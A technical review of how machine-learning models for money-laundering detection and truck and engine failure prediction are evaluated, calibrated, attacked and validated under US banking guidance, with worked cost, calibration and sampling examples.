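Chen and colleagues object that AMLworld and similar datasets build laundering from a short list of templates, which a model can memorise. Their dataset, TransXion, has about 3 million payments among 50,000 customers and merchants with detailed profiles. To create the laundering schemes, a program starts with real illicit networks, edits them to evade a detector, and places them among ordinary payments.

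| Model, using payment features only | Average precision, AMLworld | Average precision, TransXion |
|---|---|---|
| Multigraph GIN | 0.638 | 0.288 |
| Multigraph PNA | 0.631 | 0.351 |
| XGBoost | 0.376 | 0.172 |
| LightGBM | 0.137 | 0.031 |

The GIN's average precision fell by more than half, while its ROC AUC fell only from 0.986 to 0.969. The tree models had no graph features here, which may explain much of why they scored lower. LightGBM's ROC AUC on TransXion was 0.41, worse than a random ordering, which suggests a fault in that baseline.

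Low scores on TransXion show that it is difficult, but they do not show that it is realistic. Its designers set out to make detection hard, and real launderers may hide their payments less carefully than an optimised program does. The customer profiles are a more practical contribution. Adding them raised average precision for all four graph networks tested and for both tree models, including from 0.288 to 0.317 for the GIN. Rerouting a payment does not change the sender's age or occupation, so such features may also make a model harder to evade, but the Delft networks did not have them.

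### What banks report

HSBC's system, Dynamic Risk Assessment, is the best documented of those in use. The bank developed it with Google and piloted it in 2021. Google Cloud then launched it as a product for other banks (Google Cloud, 2023). The system gives each customer a risk score based on payments, network behaviour and identity records, according to Finextra's *Google Cloud launches AI powered AML tech*. It is unclear from these descriptions whether the system contains a graph neural network, so the Delft results may not apply to it.

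HSBC's *Harnessing the power of AI to fight financial crime* claims that the system finds two to four times more financial crime, with 60% fewer false positives. On Google Cloud's blog, HSBC instead reports 60% fewer alerts, which would mean a higher precision. Finextra reports that more than 95% of alerts from older systems are false, so suppose the old rules raised 10,000 alerts, of which 5% were justified. If the new system finds twice as many real cases, 60% fewer false positives would mean 3,800 false alerts and a precision of 21%, while 60% fewer alerts in total would mean 3,000 false alerts and a precision of 25%. If it finds four times as many, precision would be 34% or 50%, respectively. All of these would be a large improvement on 5%.

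"Financial crime" in these claims cannot mean proven laundering, since a bank seldom learns whether its suspicions were correct. *How Google AI tech helped HSBC revolutionize its AML system* (O'Donogue, 2025) reports that in October 2025, HSBC's head of financial crime risk models put the gain at more than twice as many suspicious activity reports, produced four times faster. He added that machine learning was not the only reason. The increase in reports could mean that the bank found more criminals, or only that it reported more activity.

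Nobody outside HSBC and Google appears to have published a check of the figures. Google Cloud's product page, *Anti Money Laundering AI*, attributes them to HSBC's own measurements. The advisory firm Celent published a case study of the system for a 2023 award, but the award recognized the system rather than testing it. HSBC has since signed a wider partnership with Google, so neither company has much reason to publish unflattering results. Regulators may have examined the system, but they rarely publish such findings.

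The claims also compare the system only with the rules it replaced, so they don't show how well it detects launderers who have adapted to it. A more useful measure would be how many of the cases first exposed by someone else, such as the police or another bank, the system had already flagged. HSBC could calculate this share each year, and a fall would be a warning that launderers had found new routes.

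## Predicting vehicle and engine failures from imperfect sensor data

A manufacturer usually learns whether a predicted failure happened, because a broken part stops working, whereas most true outcomes in laundering detection stay unknown. The owner of a truck or an engine normally wants the prediction to be right. The weak point is the input data, because sensors break, software updates reset counters, and some vehicles lack measurements that others record.

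### Scania's air-pressure data

The Swedish truck maker Scania prepared *IDA2016Challenge* (2017), a widely used public dataset, for a competition. It concerns a component of the air pressure system, which supplies compressed air for braking and changing gear. Each row describes one truck in 170 columns with anonymised names. Some columns are plain counters, and others are histogram bins that record, for instance, how often the outside temperature was below −20 °C, from −20 to 0, from 0 to 20, or higher.

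The training set has 60,000 trucks, and the component had failed in 1,000 of them. The other 59,000 are not healthy trucks, because each had a failure somewhere else. Contestants predicted the outcome for 16,000 further trucks and paid 10 for every needless check by a mechanic and 500 for every faulty truck they missed. The three best results were:

| Place | Needless checks | Missed failures | Total cost |
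|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 542 | 9 | 9,920 |
| 2 | 490 | 12 | 10,900 |
| 3 | 398 | 15 | 11,480 |

The winners made the most mistakes, 551 compared with 413 for third place, but more of their mistakes were cheap. The ranking also depends on very few trucks, since the winners would have come second if they had missed two more failures.

### When to inspect

The two costs determine the threshold. If a truck's component has probability p of being faulty, leaving the truck on the road has an expected cost of 500p. Sending it to a mechanic has an expected cost of 10(1 − p), because the check is wasted only if the component is fine. An inspection is the cheaper choice when

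10(1 − p) < 500p, or p > 10/510 ≈ 1.96%

A truck that is 97% likely to be fine should therefore still go to the workshop. The average truck in the training set has a risk of 1.67%, just below the threshold, so a company without a model would do best to inspect no trucks. Inspecting none would cost 500,000 on the training set, or 8.33 per truck, while inspecting all would cost 590,000. The winning entry's predictions resulted in a cost of 0.62 per truck on the test set.

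The threshold is only as accurate as the cost estimates used to set it. The 500 assigned to a breakdown almost certainly does not include the cost of an accident caused by failed brakes. If a missed failure cost 5,000, the threshold would fall to 0.2%.

### Calibration

The rule also assumes that the model's probabilities are right. If a model halves every probability, a truck with a true risk of 3% gets an estimate of 1.5% and stays on the road. The rule then wrongly leaves every truck with a true risk between 1.96% and 3.92% on the road. For 1,000 trucks with a true risk of 3%, the expected cost of leaving them all on the road is 15,000, compared with 9,700 for inspecting them.

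Halving the probabilities leaves the order of the trucks unchanged, so ROC AUC and PR-AUC stay the same. A company that chose its model by either measure would not notice the problem. The model lacks calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a calibrated model gives each truck in a large group a 3% risk, about 3% of them turn out to be faulty.

To check calibration, a tester groups trucks with similar predictions and counts the failures in each group. Near the threshold this takes a lot of data. If a calibrated model predicts a 2% risk for each of 1,000 trucks, about 20 should fail, but chance alone could easily make it 12 or 28. If the model predicted only half the true risk, about 40 would fail, and a tester would notice the difference. With only 100 trucks, the expected failures would be two and four, which are too close to tell apart.

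Methods for handling rare events often worsen calibration. Beikmohammadi, Hamian and colleagues (2024), in *A Cost-Sensitive Transformer Model for Prognostics under Highly Imbalanced Industrial Data*, combine a network with a resampler, which changes the proportion of failures in the training data. If a resampler makes the two classes equally common in Scania's data, it multiplies the odds of failure by 59. A truck exactly at the threshold has true odds of 1 to 50, but a model trained on the balanced data would give it odds of 59 to 50, or a probability of 54%.

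The usual default threshold of 50% would therefore be nearly right for such a model, but only because Scania's cost ratio of 50 happens to be close to the ratio of 59 other trucks to each failure. Applying the 1.96% rule to the same scores would mean inspecting every truck with a true risk above 0.034%. Dividing the predicted odds by 59 corrects this. The company can instead try many thresholds on held-back trucks and keep the one with the lowest total cost. This works even with badly calibrated scores, as long as they rank the trucks well, but the company has to repeat the search whenever costs or trucks change.

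One such change arises from the dataset itself, in which every truck has a failure of some kind. Suppose a company applies the model to its whole fleet, where one truck in 600 has the fault, rather than one in 60 as in the dataset. If the healthy trucks look like the ones with other failures, a predicted risk of 10% corresponds to a true risk of about 1.1%, which is too low to justify the cost of an inspection.

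### Component X

The air-pressure data contain one row per truck and no history. Scania later released repeated readings from another part, which *SCANIA Component X dataset* (Kharazian, Lindgren and colleagues, 2024) describes as an anonymised engine component. The training set has about 1.1 million readouts from 23,550 trucks, and workshops repaired or replaced the component in 2,272 of the trucks.

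The model has to place each truck's latest readout in one of five classes, according to the time left before failure. The unit of time is confidential. Scania's experts set the following costs:

| Actual time left | Predicted: over 48 | 24–48 | 12–24 | 6–12 | 0–6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 48 | 0 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| 24–48 | 200 | 0 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 12–24 | 300 | 200 | 0 | 7 | 8 |
| 6–12 | 400 | 300 | 200 | 0 | 7 |
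| 0–6 | 500 | 400 | 300 | 200 | 0 |

With five classes, no single threshold can determine the prediction, so the model's user calculates the expected cost of each possible prediction and picks the lowest. This means multiplying the probability of each actual class by the cost of making that prediction for that class, then adding up the results. If a truck has a 97% chance of having more than 48 steps left, a 1.5% chance of failing within 6, and a 0.5% chance of being in each class in between, predicting "over 48" has an expected cost of 12.0. Predicting "0–6" has an expected cost of 9.8, the lowest of the five, so the most urgent warning is the right choice even though the truck is almost certainly fine.

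Simple strategies set a useful minimum standard here too. On the 5,045 test trucks, predicting "over 48" for every truck costs 56,100. Predicting "0–6" for every truck, which means sending them all to the workshop, costs 49,671, and a model that costs more than that is worse than this simple strategy.

Good probabilities for the middle classes are hard to obtain. Of the 5,046 trucks in the validation set, only 14 fall in the 12–24 class and 16 in the 24–48 class, which is too few to check calibration.

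The failure labels are uncertain because Scania counts a component as failed if a workshop changed it or recorded a repair, even if a mechanic replaced a working part as a precaution. Scania also has only its own workshops' records, and it left out trucks without a complete service history. The data don't cover owners who use independent garages, who may drive and maintain their trucks differently.

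### Missing and faulty readings

Less than 1% of the values in each Component X column are missing. Kharazian and colleagues give three causes: the truck lacks the sensor, its software does not log the signal, or communication with the control unit failed. Two of these depend on how the truck was built or configured, so the gaps are not random. A model can learn that a gap indicates an older truck, which may help until a software update starts logging the signal. The prediction may then change even though the truck's condition has not changed.

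XGBoost, a tree-based model, learns at each split which branch to use when a value is missing. An ordinary neural network needs a number in every column, so someone has to fill the gaps first. The source code for the *aps_failure* dataset in TorchUncertainty, a library for research on uncertain predictions, fills each gap in the air-pressure data with the column's average. This makes a truck with many gaps look like an average truck, which is dangerous if the gaps come from a failing control unit. It can also make the data inconsistent. If three of four temperature bins are known, filling the fourth with an average rarely gives the correct total.

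Beikmohammadi and colleagues instead use regression to predict missing values from the other columns. They tested their network on the air-pressure dataset and on SECOM, an industrial failure dataset. Regression preserves the relations between columns better than filling in an average does, but it also hides which values were missing. An extra column marking the filled values would keep that information, but with the risk described above if logging changes.

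Wrong values can do more damage than missing ones because nothing marks them as wrong. Scania's counters may restart from zero when a control unit receives new software. Suppose a counter of distance driven stands at 400,000 km, resets, and reads 8,000 km a month later. A model that uses only the latest value would treat an old component as nearly new. Repeated readouts make the error easy to find, since a running total cannot fall. The air-pressure data has only one row per truck, so this check is impossible there. Kharazian and colleagues say that Scania's processing corrects most such errors but might not catch them all.

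A small sensor error can leave a histogram unchanged or move all of its counts to another bin. If a thermometer reads two degrees high, a truck that always drives at 10 °C stays in the bin from 0 to 20 °C and its data do not change, but a truck that always drives at 19 °C has all its readings moved to the next bin. Stability tests that let each column change by the same small ε would miss this, because the error moves the whole count from one column to another and leaves the rest unchanged.

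Decision trees probably handle very large sensor errors better than neural networks do. If a sensor reports 960 °C instead of 96, a tree treats the reading like any other value above its highest split for that sensor. A ReLU network's score can keep growing linearly with the reading, which pushes the predicted probability towards 0 or 1. Khokhar, in a doctoral thesis on classifiers for critical systems, cites research showing that such networks are almost always highly confident far from their training data. Limiting each column to a fixed range would remove most of this difference. Neither model is inherently protected against a sensor stuck at a normal value.

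These are reasons to expect differences, but the differences have not been measured. Kharazian and colleagues list earlier work that applied boosted trees and several kinds of network to the Scania data, but ranking models by total cost is unreliable when a few missed failures decide the order. A better comparison would test a network and a tree model on the same trucks, add the same sensor faults to the data for both, and report how much each model's total cost rises. The closest evidence so far is the test by Jiang and colleagues, in which trees did best on skewed columns. Running totals of distance or operating hours are often skewed, so boosted trees are a sensible first choice for such data.

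### New trucks and new faults

Scania randomly split the Component X trucks into 70% for training and 15% each for validation and testing. The mix of engine types and other specifications is nearly the same in all three parts. A good test score therefore shows that a model works on other trucks of the same kind, but not how well it would work on next year's trucks or in a country with colder winters. With timestamped bank data, researchers can at least test a model on months later than those it was trained on. The public Scania data contain only relative times, so outsiders cannot tell older trucks from newer ones.

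Researchers could still imitate a change of fleet by removing every truck with one value of a specification from the training set and testing on those trucks alone. The data include eight specifications per truck, such as engine type and wheel configuration, under anonymous names. Khokhar describes a similar test for unfamiliar faults, in which one kind of anomaly appears only in the test data. If the total cost rises sharply on the held-out trucks, the manufacturer should collect failure data from a new model before relying on predictions for it.

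The same reasoning applies to production lines, where a new supplier or a recalibrated machine can shift many measurements at once. A factory can test the model on parts that inspectors have already checked, but a truck maker has to wait until enough trucks of the new type break down, which could take years for a durable component.

### Attacks on remaining-life predictions

Some models predict a machine's remaining useful life, the time until it fails. Researchers have studied attacks on these models using data from C-MAPSS, a NASA simulation of aircraft engines. According to *DODEM* (2023), a paper on defending industrial models against attacks, the data include 21 sensor readings and three operating settings for each engine cycle. The training records continue until the engine fails, but the test records stop earlier, and the model has to predict how many cycles remain.

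Mode, Calyam and Hoque (2019), in *False Data Injection Attacks in Internet of Things and Deep Learning*, fed false readings, either continuously or for a limited period, to three networks trained on these data. Two of them, an LSTM and a GRU, read the cycles in sequence, and the third was a convolutional network, which looks for patterns in short stretches. All three networks made badly wrong predictions even when only a few sensors were affected.

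Mode and Hoque followed this with *Crafting Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Based Prognostics (Extended Version)* (2020), which attacks the same three types of network with adversarial examples, or readings altered to fool a network. It also tests whether examples made for one network fool the others. Researchers later used the same method to expose weaknesses in tree models of credit risk. Before any attack, the most accurate of the three networks was a GRU that read 80 cycles at a time.

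A long input window gives an attacker many places to make small changes. With 21 sensors and 80 cycles, the network receives 1,680 numbers. Suppose that raising any one of them by one standard deviation changes the predicted remaining life by half a cycle, up or down. An attacker who moves every number by a tenth of a standard deviation in whichever direction raises the prediction adds 1,680 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 84 cycles to it. Random errors of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the prediction by only about two cycles.

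Predicting too long a life is the dangerous error, and NASA's scoring formula for these data reflects this. If d is the predicted life minus the true life, the penalty for one engine is

- e^(d/10) − 1 if the prediction is too long
- e^(−d/13) − 1 if it is too short

A prediction that is 30 cycles too long receives a penalty of about 19 points, and one that is 30 cycles too short receives 9. Adding the 84 extra cycles from the example to a correct prediction would result in a penalty of about 4,400 points for a single engine. The network in *Predictive Maintenance* (2026), a study aimed at combat aircraft, received 320 penalty points in total on the simplest C-MAPSS test set.

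That study also claims "high architectural robustness", but its evidence is that repeated training runs gave similar results. The average error was 13.86 cycles, with a spread of 0.58, and the main reported figure of 13.28 is at the favourable end of that range. Similar results across runs do not show that the predictions would stay accurate if a sensor were faulty or its readings were falsified.

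### Who would falsify a sensor reading

A fraudster has to submit a payment to steal money, and so controls part of the record. In maintenance, people with a motive to falsify the data often lack access to it. An aircraft's operator has access to its sensors but good reason to want them accurate. A hostile state or an extortionist might want an engine to fail, but would first have to break into the system that carries the readings, and with that much control may have simpler ways to cause harm than slightly changing 1,680 numbers.

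The two overlap more often in ordinary commerce. The seller of a used truck gains if a worn component looks healthy. An owner whose warranty is about to expire gains if a healthy component looks worn, because the manufacturer then pays for a new one. A workshop earns money from repairs, and Kharazian and colleagues explain that its staff can read a truck's stored data through a cable. These people probably don't have the model's weights, so a realistic test would use crude changes, such as a reset counter or a disconnected sensor. Those faults are also common by accident, so protecting against them would be worthwhile even if nobody cheated.

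Scania's failure labels come from invoices and work orders, so a workshop that bills for a replacement it never made adds a false failure to the training data. This amounts to data poisoning, although the workshop does it for the money. It would take many such invoices to change the predictions for a whole fleet, but fewer for a rare type of truck.

There is much less evidence on attacks here than in finance. The attack studies above date from 2019 to 2023 and use engine data from one simulator, while many of the credit and fraud studies used real loans and payments. Scania's real data are a poor substitute because the column names are secret. A tester can require that counters never decrease, but cannot write a rule linking engine hours to fuel use without knowing which columns record them. Manufacturers are reluctant to release more because, as Kharazian and colleagues point out, the data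 reveal how often their parts fail.

### Limiting false alarms from sensor noise

If the size of the sensor noise is known, a manufacturer can calculate how often it will cause false alarms. *Performance Bounds for Neural Network Estimators* (Hashemi, Fazlyab and Ruths, 2021) does this for a fault detector in which a network predicts the next sensor reading from recent ones. The detector raises an alarm when the actual reading is far from the prediction. The calculation resembles the interval bounds used to certify fraud alerts, but here the measured noise determines the size of the input range.

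For example, suppose a detector uses one temperature sensor and one past reading. Its network predicts that the temperature's distance from normal will shrink to 0.8 times its current value, and 95% of the sensor's errors are smaller than 0.5 °C.

1. The sensor reads 3.0 °C above normal, so the network predicts 2.4.
2. The true value could be anywhere from 2.5 to 3.5, so the prediction could be off by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.
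3. The next reading has its own error of up to 0.5.
4. The detector therefore allows a difference of 0.9 and raises an alarm only below 1.5 or above 3.3.

If the network's model of the machine is accurate, a false alarm requires at least one of the two sensor errors to exceed 0.5 °C. The chance of that is at most 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%. For a network that reads the current measurement and N earlier ones, with a share p of errors inside the assumed limit, the general formula is

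false alarm rate ≤ 1 − p^(N+2)

With several sensors, the range becomes an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere that accounts for errors that tend to occur together. Hashemi and colleagues use optimisation to find an ellipsoid that contains every prediction the network could make within the noise limits. They tested the detector on two small simulated systems.

| System | Upper limit on false alarms | Measured false alarms | Alarm rate with a fault |
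|---|---|---|---|
| Slider on a rotating beam | 14.26% | 0.7% | 27.17% with vibration; 25.35% with a shifted sensor |
| Two water tanks | 22.62% | 0% | 58.1% with a partly blocked drain |

The measured rates stayed far below the limits. A plant that needed a guarantee of 0.7% for the slider would have to assume noise ranges about 42% wider, and the detector would then miss more faults. The formula gives no guarantee about missed faults. In the slider test, about three quarters of the readings from a faulty system raised no alarm, although a lasting fault gives the detector many chances to catch it.

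The guarantee also depends on assumptions that a worn sensor can violate. Hashemi and colleagues assume that errors average zero, that each error is independent of the last, and that the network's own prediction error is negligible. A sensor that always reads one degree high violates the first two. In the temperature example, the extra degree raises the prediction by 0.8 and the next reading by 1.0. The resulting difference is only 0.2, well inside the allowed 0.9, so the detector would probably never flag the fault. A second sensor or regular calibration in the workshop is a better remedy for this fault than a tighter bound.

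### Withholding uncertain predictions

A safety monitor checks each prediction and withholds the ones that look unreliable, so that a person can decide. Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues (2026), in *Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers*, present SPROUT, a monitor that works with any classifier that returns probabilities. It calculates several signs of uncertainty for each row:

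- how evenly the classifier spreads its probability over the classes
- whether other models, such as XGBoost, agree with the prediction
- whether models trained on different parts of the data agree with one another
- whether similar rows get the same prediction
- how badly a network trained to reproduce normal rows reproduces this one

A random forest then uses these signs to determine whether to withhold the prediction. It was trained on the errors of nine types of classifier on 26 other datasets, so new users don't have to retrain it. Agreement between models was the most informative sign. The classifier's own probabilities contributed little, which is a reason not to rely on the common practice of reviewing cases with scores near the threshold.

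The clearest result was on a network intrusion dataset. A logistic regression was wrong on 22.63% of the rows, and SPROUT withheld 22.64% of its predictions, including every error and almost no correct predictions. Other results were weaker. On another intrusion dataset, SPROUT withheld about as many predictions from TabNet, a neural network, as there were errors, but it missed a good share of the errors and withheld correct predictions instead.

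Evidence on machine failures is less detailed. SPROUT's collection includes Scania's air-pressure data, but the published charts of individual results omit that dataset. They do include results for classifiers that learn without labels on a dataset of mechanical failures in power plants. SPROUT at least halved the share of undetected wrong predictions on that dataset. It also made these classifiers about five times slower, and classifiers trained with labels about four times slower. The slowdown could matter for a card payment, but it hardly matters for a truck whose data arrive once a week.

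SPROUT also counts every error equally, although some errors cost Scania more than others. A monitor for trucks should be judged by the cost of the errors it prevents, and above all by how many missed failures it catches.

If a mechanic has to inspect the truck whenever the monitor withholds a prediction, withholding costs as much as raising an alert, and the monitor is only a complicated way of lowering the alert threshold. The monitor becomes useful if there is a cheaper form of review, such as an engineer who studies the truck's recent readouts at a cost of 2. Assuming the engineer is always right, the expected cost for a truck with a 1% risk is 5.0 if it stays on the road, 9.9 for a workshop check and 2.0 for the review, and review is the cheapest choice for every risk between 0.4% and 80%. If the engineer is sometimes wrong, the range narrows by an amount that depends on how many faults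 an expert can find in the readouts that the model has missed.

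## How US banks validate fraud and anti-money-laundering models

Government examiners may ask a US bank how it knows that its model for finding fraud or money laundering works, whereas a truck maker can decide for itself how thoroughly to test a failure model. Banks answer examiners through model validation, an independent check that a model is sound and fit for its use.

SR 11-7 was the main reference for validating these models for fifteen years. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued this guidance in April 2011, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with the Federal Reserve's 12-page *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also known as SR 26-2.

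The agencies also withdrew their 2021 statement on how SR 11-7 applied to AML systems. Banking Exchange's *Regulators reviewing money laundering artificial intelligence rules* reported that the agencies had acknowledged in that statement that some banks use no such models for AML or have no formal framework for managing them. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, also lists the withdrawal of the model-risk booklet in the OCC's handbook and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring. The body of the new guidance does not mention money laundering, so banks have to work out for themselves how the general advice applies to an AML network.

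### Which models and banks the guidance covers

The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into numerical estimates. A network that gives each account a laundering score fits this definition, but a fixed rule that raises an alert for every cash deposit above $9,000 does not, because the agencies exclude deterministic rules that don't use such theories. Rules that a program has fitted to past data, like the ones eBay's researchers tested, are harder to classify.

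The agencies exclude generative and agentic AI from the scope on the grounds that both are new and changing fast. Other AI models are in scope, including the fraud and AML networks in the earlier sections. But the agencies do not define "generative". A payment model could be trained to generate the next purchase in a customer's history but used at the bank only to score fraud, and the bank could argue either that the model is generative or that it is not.

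The exclusion can also mean that two sets of guidance cover what a customer experiences as a single decision. On 4 November 2026 the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a separate framework, mainly for generative and agentic systems, which it calls "Super Intelligence", the government's new term for AI. A footnote refers examiners to the April guidance for everything else. According to the National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* (2026), examiners may look more closely at systems that release fraud holds. If a network blocks a payment and an AI agent decides whether to release it, examiners could use the April guidance for the network and the November framework for the agent.

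The agencies expect the April guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it can also apply to a smaller bank with many complex models or unusual activities. A $5 billion bank that buys the same AML network as a $500 billion bank gets the same weaknesses, but the agencies generally let the smaller bank rely on its own risk practices.

### What the law still requires

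The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies state that they will not criticise a bank for departing from it. According to a footnote, however, they may still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to "unsafe or unsound practices". The scope of this exception depends on what counts as unsafe or unsound, and the OCC's list of *2026 bulletins* (2026) includes a final rule on that subject from 27 August. The same footnote cites existing regulations of all three agencies, so the principle that guidance does not bind banks predates this guidance.

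AML duties come from the Bank Secrecy Act and its regulations, which guidance cannot waive. A bank must have an AML programme with internal controls, a responsible officer, staff training and independent testing. It must also identify its customers, keep records and report suspicious activity. These duties don't require a bank to use a neural network and set no minimum recall for one. The OCC proposed new programme requirements on 7 April 2026 but had not listed a final version by 13 November.

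Suppose a software fault keeps a tenth of a bank's international transfers out of its monitoring system for a year. Under the guidance, examiners could not criticise the bank merely for skipping the data check that would have revealed the fault. They could act if the bank failed to report suspicious transfers as a result, but by then the model would already have missed them.

The independent testing that the law requires also covers more than model validation does, but in less depth. For example, an auditor can confirm that analysts clear alerts on time and still not examine the cases that never triggered an alert.

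### Validating one laundering network

Take a bank with $80 billion in assets. Each month its graph network scores two million accounts, and about 5,000 of them score above the alert threshold. Analysts find 500 of those suspicious enough to report. (All the figures are invented.)

Before testing a model, the bank decides how much scrutiny it needs. The agencies suggest basing this on the model's purpose and how much the bank's decisions depend on it. They generally treat models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements as riskier than others, so the AML network needs a thorough validation even though it generates no revenue.

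To assess **conceptual soundness**, the validator examines the model's design, assumptions and choice of data. If the network passes messages for only two rounds, the validator should ask how it would recognise money that moves through five intermediaries. Nobody can derive a graph network from a theory of laundering, but the agencies accept that for some models it is more practical to measure which inputs drive the scores, or to compare the model with others. Boosted trees with graph features are the obvious comparison, since they did best in the AMLworld tests. If the network does no better than these trees, the bank has little reason to accept a model that is harder to explain.

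**Data checks.** The validator compares the network's input with the bank's own ledgers. Suppose the ledgers show 41.2 million payments in March, but only 40.9 million reached the network. Only 0.7% of payments are missing, but if they are all international transfers, and the bank handles 1.2 million of those a month, then the network received no data on a quarter of them. So the validator should compare totals for each type of payment separately. It should also check the labels, because most of them record an analyst's suspicion and some will be wrong.

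**Outcomes analysis** compares the model's outputs with what actually happened. The agencies mention tests on data the model has not seen, including data from a later period. For the AML network, a validator might train on payments up to June and test on July to September. Precision is easy to calculate. If 500 of 5,000 alerts were justified, it is 10%. Recall is much harder to calculate because the bank knows almost nothing about the accounts it did not flag.

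After approval, the bank monitors changes in its products, customers and data. It might track the population stability index, although that index can miss changes among rare cases. A more specific trigger for review would be the launch of instant payments, which let money pass through five accounts in minutes when this always took days in the network's training data. SR 11-7 called for a review of each model at least once a year. The new guidance sets no timetable and lets the frequency depend on the model.

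The agencies want the people who challenge a model to have enough expertise, independence and standing in the bank to get it changed. They state that the quality of a validation depends more on its rigour than on how the bank is organised. This flexibility can help small teams, but it also makes it easier for a bank to let developers approve one another's work. If the need is urgent, a bank may use a model before validation is complete, provided it limits the use or monitors the results more closely. This is reasonable during a sudden wave of fraud, because waiting three months for a full validation would be expensive.

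### Models from a vendor

Many banks buy a model instead of building one, and the vendor may refuse to reveal its code, training data or method. The agencies still expect the bank to understand the model's design and performance, monitor its results, and document any changes the bank makes to suit its business.

A bank without the network's weights cannot run a gradient attack, but it can submit its own past cases and altered copies of them if the contract allows enough queries. It can also ask the vendor for test results. These need care because the vendor chooses which tests to run and which figures to publish. A percentage also means little without its baseline, as with the claims about HSBC's system.

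A shared vendor also creates a risk that no single validation can measure. If ten banks use the same network, a launderer who learns to evade it at one bank may be able to evade it at all ten. The agencies ask each bank to consider how its own models depend on common data and methods. In September 2026 they proposed new guidance on managing outside suppliers, and in November they extended the comment period, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026).

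### Testing below the alert threshold

The bank can estimate how many suspicious cases the AML network misses by reviewing some of the cases it did not flag. Suppose 20,000 accounts scored just under the threshold. Analysts review a random 400 of them and find that 6, or 1.5%, are suspicious. At that rate, the bank would estimate about 300 missed cases among the 20,000.

Six is a small number, so the estimate is rough. The textbook margin of error, *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), gives 60 to 540 cases, but it works badly when the count is this low. Wilson's interval is more reliable:

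( *p* + z²/2*n* ± z√( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + z²/4*n*² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/*n* )

With a sample of 400 accounts, the 95% Wilson range for the rate is 0.69% to 3.23%, or roughly 140 to 650 missed cases. A stricter method lowers the bottom of the range to about 110. Reviewing 1,600 accounts and finding 24 suspicious would narrow the Wilson range to about 200 to 440 missed cases, but would require four times as many reviews.

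The bank can now estimate recall for the top 25,000 accounts. It caught 500 of about 800 suspicious accounts, or 63%, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 78%. The bank's managers could not learn this from a report that states only the 10% precision.

Recall over all two million accounts could be far lower. If one in 2,000 of the remaining 1,975,000 accounts is suspicious, the network misses almost 1,000 more cases and its overall recall is 28%. The bank would learn little from random sampling at that rate, because a review of 400 of those accounts would most likely find nothing, and that result would still be consistent with almost 15,000 missed cases. The bank learns more about accounts with very low scores from cases that the police or another bank exposed first.

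Whether to lower the threshold is a separate decision. Flagging all 20,000 accounts in the band would raise alerts from 5,000 to 25,000, and analysts would find one suspicious case per 67 extra reviews, compared with one per ten reviews now. The bank might do better by flagging only the upper half of the band. Suppose 200 of the reviewed accounts came from that half and included five of the six suspicious cases. Flagging it would then catch an estimated 250 of the 300 suspicious cases with half the extra reviews. But a split at least that uneven happens by chance about one time in five, so the bank should take a larger sample before acting on it.

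Analysts who know that the model cleared an account may expect to find nothing, so the bank should mix the 400 accounts in with ordinary alerts. It should also repeat the test regularly, because a growing share of suspicious accounts just below the threshold could mean that launderers have learned roughly where it is. The test would not detect an attack that pushes scores far below the threshold.

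### Small changes and deliberate evasion

The 2026 guidance gives general advice to assess a model's reliability and limitations, the quality of its inputs, and its results on unusual cases. It does not specifically recommend testing below the threshold, testing how small changes to the inputs affect a prediction, or testing whether someone could evade the model on purpose.

SR 11-7 recommended sensitivity analysis, which checks how much small changes in the inputs change the output, and it treated unexpectedly large changes in the output as a possible sign of an unstable model. Sensitivity analysis is similar to testing perturbation stability, but it usually changes one input at a time, while an attacker would change several together. The new guidance omits this recommendation. Banks can still run the test, and many probably will because their procedures already include it, but a bank that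 starts from the new guidance will not find it there.

For the AML network, a validator could reroute known illicit payments, as in the Delft group's criminal threat model, and count how many alerts disappear. For a fraud model, the altered payments have to obey the data's rules during the attack, as FraudBench's stricter protocols require. In both cases, the validator should report which columns or payments the attack could change, the limit on those changes, and the model's recall and false positive rate before and after the attack.

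### What robustness evidence could look like

In *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning*, Baviskar (2025) tries to present such results in a form that a bank's risk managers can use. Baviskar, an independent researcher, trained a network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units to predict credit defaults. A ten-step white-box PGD attack could then change each standardised column by up to 0.05.

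| Measure | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| ROC AUC | 0.735 | 0.658 |
| Accuracy | 81.3% | 74.3% |
| Calibration error | 0.045 | 0.081 |
| Expected loss | 15,071 | 15,841 |
| Loss exceeded in 5% of scenarios | 37,376 | 38,141 |
| Average loss in the worst 5% of scenarios | 53,814 | 54,192 |

Calibration error is the average gap between predicted and observed default rates. The losses are in arbitrary units. A cruder, single-step attack lowered the AUC almost as much. The AUC was about 0.71 with a budget of 0.01 and about 0.56 with a budget of 0.10, which is not far from random guessing.

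Managers are most likely to notice the expected loss figure, which is easy to misread. Baviskar calculates it by multiplying each borrower's probability of default by the amount owed and the share the bank would lose. If those probabilities come from the model, as the formula suggests, the 5% rise is in the bank's forecast and does not mean that the bank loses 5% more money. The attack pushes every score in the wrong direction, so it makes good borrowers, who are normally the majority, look riskier. Borrowers who expect to default would only try to look safer, which would lower the bank's forecast while its actual losses rose.

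Adversarial training raised the AUC under attack from 0.658 to 0.666, recovering only about a ninth of the AUC lost to the attack. It improved calibration more, cutting calibration error under attack from 0.081 to about 0.03. Baviskar calls the recovery substantial, which is fair for calibration but overstates the gain in AUC.

Baviskar does not name the credit dataset and only outlines how the method would extend to fraud. The attack keeps each column within its limits but ignores relations between columns, so some altered records may be impossible. The paper's formula for the best alert threshold is also inverted, and gives 98% instead of 2% with the costs from Scania's air-pressure competition. Baviskar chose the thresholds used in the paper by trying many values, so the mistake may not have affected the results, but a validator should not copy the formula.

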